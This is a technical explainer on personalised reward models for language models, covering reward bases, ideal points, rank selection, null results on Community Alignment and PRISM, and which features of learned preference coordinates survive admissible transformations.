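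Real preferences have some structure, but they rarely fit exactly in a few dimensions. Dvořák and colleagues report that at least 91.5 per cent of the sets of rankings in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, don't fit exactly in a plane. But one careless ranking among thousands can rule out an exact fit, and a plane that misplaces a few people may still predict most choices well. The developer therefore also needs to measure how well the plane predicts choices.

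### Fitting a reward basis

Imagine a table with a row for each person, a column for each response, and that person's reward for that response in each cell. For 1,000 people and 10,000 responses, the table has 10 million cells, and votes provide information about very few of them. A reward basis assumes that the table is a product of two much smaller ones:

*P* = *WR*.

*W* holds each person's weights, and *R* holds each response's score on each shared function. With five functions, the two tables together have 55,000 cells. The rank is the number of functions.

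New responses have no column in *R*, so a chatbot needs functions that can score any text. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) computes these scores from a language model's vector for the prompt and response. In the simplest version, the language model stays frozen and a learned matrix turns its vector into the *K* scores. Training fits this matrix and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on each person's own votes. For a new user, *LoRe* keeps the functions fixed and learns only their weights.

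LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose one function measures plainness and the other caution, and a new user compares five pairs in which the first response is 2 units plainer and 1 unit less cautious. If *w* is the weight on plainness, the predicted log-odds of choosing the plainer response are 2*w* − (1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 1. If the user picks the plainer response in four pairs, the best estimate of *w* is 0.80. If they pick it in three, the estimate is 0.47, so one different choice can change which quality they appear to value more.

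*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method designed to make each vote more informative. PReF allows weights of either sign. It starts from a standard matrix factorisation of the votes, then adjusts the functions and weights to make the votes as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. To learn a new user's weights, it repeatedly has them compare the pair whose predicted reward gap is most uncertain, which takes about 10 to 20 answers.

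In a test with real users, PReF's personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time. A change that suits nearly everyone could also beat the default, so this figure alone doesn't show how much the personal weights contributed.

### Ideal points in alignment

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, brought ideal points into AI alignment. PAL learns a function *f* that maps responses into a space where distance should match people's judgements. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B rises with B's squared distance from the person's ideal point minus A's. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, so a new user again needs only a few weights.

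The averaging limits who PAL can represent. If the prototypes have ideal caution levels of 2 and 5, and *f* leaves the scale unchanged, no weights can represent a user whose ideal is 8.

PAL also has a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, which makes sense if a user wants caution about medicines but not about recipes. This version scores a response by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, rather than measuring distance. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of a reward basis, so a result for "PAL" may not be evidence for ideal points.

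Chen and colleagues also argue that datasets whose annotators follow rigid rubrics "wash away" differences between people. A personalised model trained on such data can't recover those differences.

### Choosing the rank

A higher rank can represent more kinds of disagreement but needs more data. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) quantify this drawback for a related model, which predicts people's weights from information such as age and education. With 20 facts about each person and 4,096 features of each response, an unrestricted model has 81,920 unknowns, while a model of rank 3 has about 12,350. Their upper bound on the reward lost through estimation error grows roughly with the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank about doubles the bound.

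The best rank also depends on the constraints on the weights. If weights can have either sign, one function can represent two groups with opposite tastes. If they must be non-negative, as in LoRe, one function gives everyone the same ranking, so representing both groups takes two functions, one the negative of the other.

A developer can choose the rank by testing on held-out votes, as with the dimension of a skew-symmetric embedding, but should also test on people left out of training. The comparison should include a model that gives everyone the same weights, so that the developer can tell whether the personal coordinates help at all.

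### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, make this comparison directly. They split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation:

*w*ᵤ = *w̄* + δᵤ.

Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population, and any resulting loss of accuracy measures the personal part's contribution. The method, RBD, allows weights of either sign and penalises large rewards and large deviations separately.

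The study used two datasets that record who cast each vote. The sample from Community Alignment had 200 people, with a median of 225 pairs each. PRISM had 1,029 people but far less data on each, with a median of 15 held-out pairs. For both datasets, a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters represented each response as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

On Community Alignment, the original reward model predicted 64.0 per cent of held-out choices. RBD scored 3.0 points higher, but none of this gain came from the personal part. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The personal part also didn't help when the researchers removed the penalty on deviations or looked only at people with at least 200 pairs.

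Learning weights for new people didn't help either. The researchers fitted the shared part on 140 people, then learned deviations for the other 60. With five votes each, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared weights alone, and with 50 votes it was 0.5 points lower.

These results could mean that the method can't detect personal differences, so the researchers also tested it on 60 synthetic users, each with known likes and dislikes across ten concepts such as confidence and formatting. A user's learned direction, meaning their weighted combination of the reward functions, predicted that user's held-out choices 40 points better than another user's direction did, averaged over four runs. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

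Another control added an artificial preference to PRISM's real response vectors, dividing people into two groups with opposite tastes. The method received 15 pairs per person. Its accuracy was 54 per cent without the added preference and 83 per cent with it.

| Data | One direction for everyone | Each person's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users, one split | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| PRISM with an added preference | 57.3% | 87.7% |
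| PRISM in the same test, nothing added | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| Community Alignment, new users with 5 votes | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Community Alignment, new users with 50 votes | 66.6% | 66.1% |

### Why LoRe had looked better

On the same Community Alignment data, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the original reward model. It had mostly memorised its training pairs, predicting 99.5 per cent of training choices but only 61 per cent of held-out ones, compared with 72.5 and 67 per cent for RBD. With one function, LoRe came within 0.4 points of the original model, but it fell behind as the number of functions increased.

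Earlier figures for LoRe were much higher because of a bug in its released code. The code left each chosen response as ordinary text but turned each rejected response into a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation in both the training and test data. When Eldagla and colleagues gave both responses the same format, LoRe's accuracy on PRISM fell from about 98 per cent to 59 per cent, the same as the original reward model's. They report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers also indicates that this bug caused the higher published figures.

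### What the null result supports

The evidence against large, consistent differences is much stronger for Community Alignment than for PRISM. Suppose a developer estimates one weight from *n* votes on pairs that differ by one unit, with odds close to even. The standard error is about 2/√*n*, or 0.52 with 15 votes. A personal estimate is then usually closer to the truth than the shared weight only if people's weights typically differ from the average by more than 0.52. A difference of that size would change an even split to 63 per cent.

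For Community Alignment, training on 60 per cent of the median 225 pairs means using about 135. The standard error is then 0.17, enough to change an even split to 54 per cent. The errors are larger in both datasets when several weights have to be estimated. A penalty on large deviations can make smaller differences useful, but it can't add information missing from the votes.

In the PRISM control, 15 pairs were enough to detect the added preference, but that preference was very strong. Its size along one direction was half the length of a typical difference between two response vectors. If real differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, their size along a random direction would be about 1/64 of that length, so the added preference was about 32 times as large. The method also had to learn only which of two groups each person belonged to, whereas real people may differ in more ways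 and less sharply.

The frozen reward model may have discarded features on which people disagree. People's tastes may also depend on the topic, in which case using one set of weights for all prompts would average them out. Using a reward basis instead of ideal points is a less likely explanation. In the expanded formula for squared distance, the only term that differs between people in a comparison is 2*u*·*a*, a weighted sum. RBD could therefore detect differences between people's ideal points if the response vectors contained the relevant coordinates, though it might miss the squared term they share.

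Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that they found no reliable benefit using their method with this representation and data. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a personalised model helps, but it doesn't show that people have the same preferences.

### Modelling uncertainty about a person

If a few votes reveal little about someone, a model can represent that uncertainty instead of using a single set of weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VRF. An encoder turns each of a person's votes into a normal distribution over possible tastes. VRF combines these distributions, giving more influence to the more precise ones. Each shared reward function also has a distribution in the same space, and the closer that distribution is to the person's,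 the more weight the function gets.

VRF then makes its predictions less confident when the reward functions disagree. If *m* is the weighted average of their reward gaps for a pair and *v* is the weighted variance, the predicted log-odds are

*m* / √(1 + π*v*/8).

For example, if a person gives equal weight to two functions with gaps of 3 and −1, *m* is 1 and *v* is 4. The formula gives a 65 per cent chance of choosing the first response, compared with 73 per cent if *v* were zero. The adjustment is the same for someone whose tastes are unknown as for someone known to value both functions equally.

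VRF did better than a shared Bradley-Terry model on three datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over people in the training data and new people.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | TL;DR summaries, 150 votes per person | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

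The largest gain is on PersonalLLM, which simulates users with different combinations of reward models, so shared functions with personal weights suit it well. Even there, LoRe and PAL did worse than one shared model. PReF scored 94.4 per cent for users in the training data but 81.1 per cent for new users, which suggests that its functions were fitted too closely to the training users.

VRF beats the shared model by 1.7 points on PRISM. This is compatible with the null result from RBD, because VRF retrains a small language model instead of using frozen vectors, and may have learned features that the frozen model lacked. But the gain may not come from knowing each person's tastes. Replacing VRF's loss with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss lowered its accuracy on PRISM to 58.2 per cent, below the shared model's. VRF's lead over PAL for new users was also largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only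 one vote from each person, from which it could learn very little about their tastes.

VRF's probabilities were more reliable on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted and actual win rates fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On the larger TL;DR dataset, the gap rose slightly. Better probabilities are useful even without a gain from personal weights, because an overconfident reward model exaggerates the differences between responses that reinforcement learning then optimises for.

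To test whether VRF's personal weights matter, researchers could keep the trained model fixed and give each person someone else's weights. If accuracy on PRISM stayed at 61.8 per cent, the gain would have come from the shared part of the model. For RBD, they could repeat the PRISM control with weaker and weaker added preferences until the method stopped detecting them, which would show how large a real difference it could have missed.

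## Deciding which features of the learned coordinates mean anything

Developers often draw conclusions that go beyond what a fitted preference space predicts. They might decide that one axis measures honesty, that two users have similar tastes, or that a medical answer is better than a spelling correction because it has a higher score. Uniqueness theorems identify the admissible transformations, which change the numbers but not the preferences they represent. A developer can test a conclusion by applying one of these transformations. If the conclusion changes, the preferences don't support it.

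This test comes from *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, which holds that a numerical statement is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every appropriate transformation. Adams, Fagot and Robinson apply the same idea to statistics such as averages in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*. If "the average temperature rose" is true in Celsius, it is also true in Fahrenheit, but "the average temperature doubled" can be true in one and false in the other.

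| Latent form | Admissible transformation | What survives | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | any strictly increasing function, which can differ between prompts | which response to a prompt is better | sizes of gaps |
| Bradley-Terry scores | one added constant per prompt | gaps between responses to the same prompt | comparisons of scores across prompts |
| Expected reward | one positive multiplier for all prompts, and one added constant per prompt | ratios of gaps, even on different prompts | the size of a single gap |
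| Additive attribute scores | one shared positive multiplier, and one added constant per attribute | ratios of steps along any attributes | which attribute contributes more to the total |
| Reward basis with unconstrained weights | any invertible change of basis, with the inverse change to everyone's weights | each person's score gaps | single functions, single weights, distances between people |
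| Skew-symmetric embedding | linear maps that preserve the skew-symmetric form | pairwise scores | lengths and angles |
| Ideal points | shifts, rotations and reflections of people and responses together | distances | single coordinates |

The table applies when the link between scores and win rates is fixed and there are enough varied responses to determine the numbers. When the responses don't determine the numbers well, the coordinates can change in more ways without changing the predicted win rates.

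The cycle of Direct, Cautious and Referral shows that pairwise scores don't determine the lengths of vectors in a skew-symmetric embedding or the angles between them. The three two-dimensional vectors had equal lengths and were 120 degrees apart. We can double every first coordinate and halve every second one without changing any pairwise score. Direct's vector is then nearly twice as long as the other two, and Cautious and Referral are only 47 degrees apart. A developer who saw only the new vectors might conclude that Cautious and Referral are similar, even though the votes are symmetric among all three responses.

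### "These users are alike"

Suppose a reward basis has two functions, plainness and caution, and three users have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.7). The third user appears closer to the second than to the first, with squared distances of 0.45 and 0.65 respectively.

Doubling everyone's weight on plainness and halving the plainness function leaves every reward unchanged. For example, a response with a plainness of 4 and a caution of 1 was worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1 to the third user, and it is still worth 1.2 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1. But the weights are now (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1.2, 0.7), so the third user is nearer to the first than to the second.

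| Squared distance from the third user | Original weights | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| To the first user | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| To the second user | 0.45 | 1.53 |

Cosine similarity has the same problem. It measures the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The third user's cosine similarity with the first rises from 0.65 to 0.86, while that with the second falls from 0.76 to 0.50.

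Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found this in recommendation systems, which also multiply a vector for each user by a vector for each item. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, reasonable rescalings of the same fitted model gave very different similarities between items. In a special case they solved exactly, one rescaling makes the similarity between any two different items zero.

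One of their remedies is to compare users by the model's predictions instead of its coordinates. A developer could choose a set of response pairs and, for any two of the three users, calculate the average squared difference between their predicted reward gaps. If half the pairs differ by one unit of plainness and half by one unit of caution, the third user is nearer the second (0.23, against 0.33 for the first). If the plainness pairs differ by two units instead, the third user is nearer the first (0.57, against 0.77 for the second). These results don't depend on how the coordinates are scaled, but they do depend on which pairs are chosen. Anyone who claims that two users are alike should therefore specify the responses on which they agree.

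### What constraints settle

A developer can reduce the freedom in the coordinates by constraining them, as LoRe does by requiring its weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Eldagla and colleagues note that without this constraint, the individual functions cannot be identified from the fit.

LoRe's constraint doesn't uniquely determine the functions or the weights either. Suppose one user has weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1) on functions φ₁ and φ₂. If we replace the functions with 1.5φ₁ − 0.5φ₂ and 1.5φ₂ − 0.5φ₁, the weights become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). These still meet the constraint and leave every reward unchanged, but the first user no longer appears to put weight on only one function.

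Data can sometimes test a limit on the sign of the weights. On synthetic users with opposing tastes, LoRe with one function, which doesn't allow negative weights, predicted 51 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 89 per cent for RBD, which does. With two functions, LoRe also reached 89 per cent, because the second function could be the negative of the first. The limit was therefore a false assumption about these users when LoRe had one function, but only a convention for writing down their rewards when it had two.

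Penalties on large coordinates can also fix the scale. Steck and colleagues show that penalising the product of the two tables of vectors leaves their relative scale free, while penalising each table separately fixes everything except rotations and reflections. Separate penalties therefore make the similarities unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity. Separate penalties also balance the squared sizes of the two tables, so the result depends on which responses are in the dataset. Adding responses that vary greatly in plainness would stretch the plainness weights, even if nobody's preferences changed.

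A third option is to require each response's vector to have length 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that enforcing this from the start of training removes the freedom to rescale the axes. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because each axis already has an arbitrary scale, which affects the angles between vectors.

The argument works only if the responses point in enough different directions. For example, vectors at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but rescaling the axes can turn them into (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. With eight functions, 36 sufficiently varied responses leave only rotations and reflections. The length limit also restricts what the model can represent, so the developer should check whether it raises the loss on held-out votes.

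The developer could fix the zero point with an anchor, for example by setting the score of a one-line referral to 0 for every prompt. "This answer scores 1.4" would then mean "this answer scores 1.4 more than the referral". More generally, Dzhafarov argues in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, Dimensional Analysis* that an unambiguous statement that fails the invariance test can be rewritten to pass it by stating the constants it depends on. The rewritten statement is meaningful, but it may not answer the developer's original question.

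### "This answer scores higher than that answer to another prompt"

Bradley-Terry training on votes between answers to the same prompt can't establish how answers to different prompts compare. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 3 and 1, and those to another score 2 and 0. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers overall will keep one from each prompt. Adding 4 to both scores for the second prompt changes no predicted vote, but the developer will then keep both answers to that prompt.

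Developers do select training data this way, and the scores are useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the highest-scoring 30 per cent of all responses gave an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Three of the six models had been trained only on pairwise preferences, which don't determine how scores should compare across prompts, but their scores still contained some useful information about that comparison.

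Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried anchoring each score by subtracting the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt. The anchored scores no longer depend on the arbitrary constants, and the ranking within each prompt stays the same. But the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. An anchored score measures how far a response is above the references for its prompt, whereas the ratings also reflected differences in quality between prompts. A statement can therefore pass the invariance test and still be the wrong basis for a decision.

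Ratings can supply the missing information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained models to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its responses. With a base model of 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected by this method were rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by a model trained only on the differences. The model trained only on differences ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1 per cent correct against 75.3), so accuracy within prompts is a poor predictor of accuracy across them.

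The useful information in raw scores is also unreliable. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the six models' scores, even though people's average ratings hardly differed between prompts. For five of the six models, a score cutoff that kept 30 per cent of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 per cent on HelpSteer2.

*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on a single scale for all prompts, using signs of satisfaction in real conversations. In the paper's own test, the model was better than conventional reward models at scoring satisfactory responses above unsatisfactory ones across prompts. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the responses it selected were rated 3.24 on average, within the range of the other six models' averages.

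Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts directly. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) explains that this works if people judge all answers by a single underlying reward, but they may not. One comparison sets the relative zero points of two prompts, and a second can test the assumption. Suppose *a* scores 1 more than *b* on the first prompt, and *c* scores 1 more than *d* on the second. If people choose *a* over *c* 62 per cent of the time, they should also choose *b* over *d* 62 per cent of the time. Otherwise, no choice of constants will put the two prompts on a common Bradley-Terry scale.

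### "Average these two reward models"

Suppose one reward model scores Direct 1 point above Cautious and another scores Cautious 1.5 points above Direct. Their average puts Cautious ahead by 0.25. If we double the first model's scores, the average puts Direct ahead by 0.25. Averaging therefore makes sense only if both models' scores are in the same unit.

Two Bradley-Terry models share a unit because their score gaps are log-odds, but averaging log-odds isn't the same as pooling the votes. If one group prefers Direct 90 per cent of the time and an equally large group prefers it 40 per cent of the time, the average log-odds correspond to 71 per cent, but the pooled win rate is 65 per cent. The average also gives more weight to the model trained on more consistent annotators, because their preferences produce larger gaps.

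If the models use different units, the developer can divide each model's scores by the typical gap between its scores for responses to the same prompt, measured on a stated set of prompts. Doubling one model's scores then doesn't change the average.

Averaging coordinates from two reward bases is meaningless unless the developer first aligns the bases. Two training runs could learn the same preferences but give the first basis function opposite signs, so the first coordinates would cancel when averaged. The developer can avoid this by averaging the predicted rewards instead.

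Kaufmann and colleagues designed a measure of learned preference strength that doesn't depend on the unit or zero of the scale. It is the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. For chatbot responses, both members of each pair should answer the same prompt. Otherwise, the arbitrary constants for different prompts would affect the correlation.

### "This axis is honesty"

If a reward basis is unconstrained, the similarity between one of its functions and an honesty direction can take almost any value without changing any predictions. Even if training fixes all distances, the space can still be rotated, and a 45-degree rotation turns weights of (1, 0) into two weights of equal size.

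Fixing the honesty axis itself isn't enough to give a person's weight on it a meaning. Suppose a user's reward is honesty + warmth. If the second axis measures warmth + 2 × honesty instead, the same reward is

−1 × honesty + 1 × (warmth + 2 × honesty).

The weight on honesty has changed from 1 to −1, although neither the honesty axis nor the user's preferences have changed. A weight on honesty means something only once all the other axes are fixed too.

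Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret whole reward directions, such as the weighted combination shared by the population, which don't depend on the choice of basis. When they need separate axes, they suggest finding the main directions along which people's rewards differ, then rotating them with varimax, a standard method for giving each axis a few large entries. This makes the axes reproducible, but preferring a few large entries is still a convention.

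Even the shared direction is more stable in its predictions than in its coordinates. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people from Community Alignment in half and fitted a shared direction to each half. The two vectors had an average cosine of only 0.37, but their scores on held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and they were almost equally accurate.

Two directions can have a negative cosine but produce similar scores when responses vary much more along some coordinates than others. Suppose the standard deviation of responses is ten times as large along the first coordinate as along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

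### How concept directions depend on the text

Eldagla and colleagues interpreted the shared direction by comparing it with directions for named concepts, such as confidence. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed in that concept, one high and one low. The concept's direction was the difference between the average vectors of the high and low responses.

They then made directions for six concepts twice, using exactly the same instructions but a different language model to write the text.

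| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

Directions made from two halves of the same model's text had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99 with each other, so sampling noise can't explain the disagreement between models. For repetition, the two models' directions were partly opposed, though both sets of text looked correct. A developer could therefore conclude that people like repetition or dislike it, depending on which model wrote the examples.

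The similarities measured with these concept directions are very small. The shared direction's strongest match was with confidence, at a cosine of 0.08, so confidence accounts for only about 0.6 per cent of its squared length. Seven of the eleven concepts matched better than random directions would, but one of them, diversity, no longer did when the second model wrote the text. The labels also overlap heavily, with a cosine of 0.98 between the directions for safety and values.

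Eldagla and colleagues recommend either reporting which model wrote the text or averaging the directions from several models. Reporting the model lets others reproduce the result but doesn't show that the label is right. Averaging works well for creativity, where the average of the two directions has a cosine of 0.99 with each. For repetition, the cosine is only 0.61, so the average may not represent either model's sense of the word.

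### Labelling preference dimensions in words

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) describes a method that starts with the labels. A language model reads pairs of options and lists reasons someone might choose each one. It then condenses these reasons into a small set of named dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. The model compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns its judgements into scores. A regression then finds the direction in an encoder's space that best predicts those scores, and the method scales this direction to length 1.

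This avoids the arbitrary choice of basis, because the language model's judgements determine the axes before anyone votes. The weights still depend on the unit chosen for each axis, so the claim that someone cares more about clarity than depth is meaningful only for specified amounts of each.

In two experiments with about 450 people each, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also predicted choices at least as well as the directions along which the options varied most. This is good evidence that the named dimensions capture something relevant to people's choices.

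The evidence for chatbot responses is weaker. The method produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, clarity and depth, but they covered only 6 per cent of the variation between responses, compared with 15 per cent for moral dilemmas and for films. The dimensions also overlapped more. On average, the other 14 could predict 46 per cent of the variation along any one dimension, compared with 12 per cent for moral dilemmas. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test these 15 dimensions on people's choices, and warn that labels may reflect the biases of the model that wrote them.

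The method also lets people correct what the model infers about them, for example by removing the statement "You love action intensity". These corrections raised accuracy on moral dilemmas by 4.5 points. They made no significant difference to accuracy on films, but people still preferred the profiles that included their corrections. So people's approval of a label is not enough to show that it describes what drives their choices.

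### What would make a label stable

To test whether an axis labelled "honesty" measures honesty, a developer could ask people which of two responses is more honest, without asking which they prefer. If the label is right, the axis should predict these judgements for new responses, including those from models that weren't used to create the label. It should also predict them better than the other labelled axes do, since two labels that predict the same judgements describe the same dimension.

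The developer can then repeat the procedure with a different language model writing the examples, a different encoder and a different half of the annotators. Vectors from different encoders aren't comparable, so the developer should instead compare the scores each version gives to a fixed set of responses. If two versions of the honesty axis order those responses differently, the label depends on the choice of language model, encoder or annotators.

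Even a stable label doesn't show that people choose responses for that quality. Xing points out that Bradley-Terry scores can reflect habits, such as picking familiar formats or concise answers, as well as considered preferences. If honest answers in the dataset are usually shorter, a positive weight on honesty may partly come from a habit of choosing short answers. The developer can test this by writing pairs of responses that differ in honesty but match in length, format and tone, and checking whether people's choices shift as much as the weight predicts.
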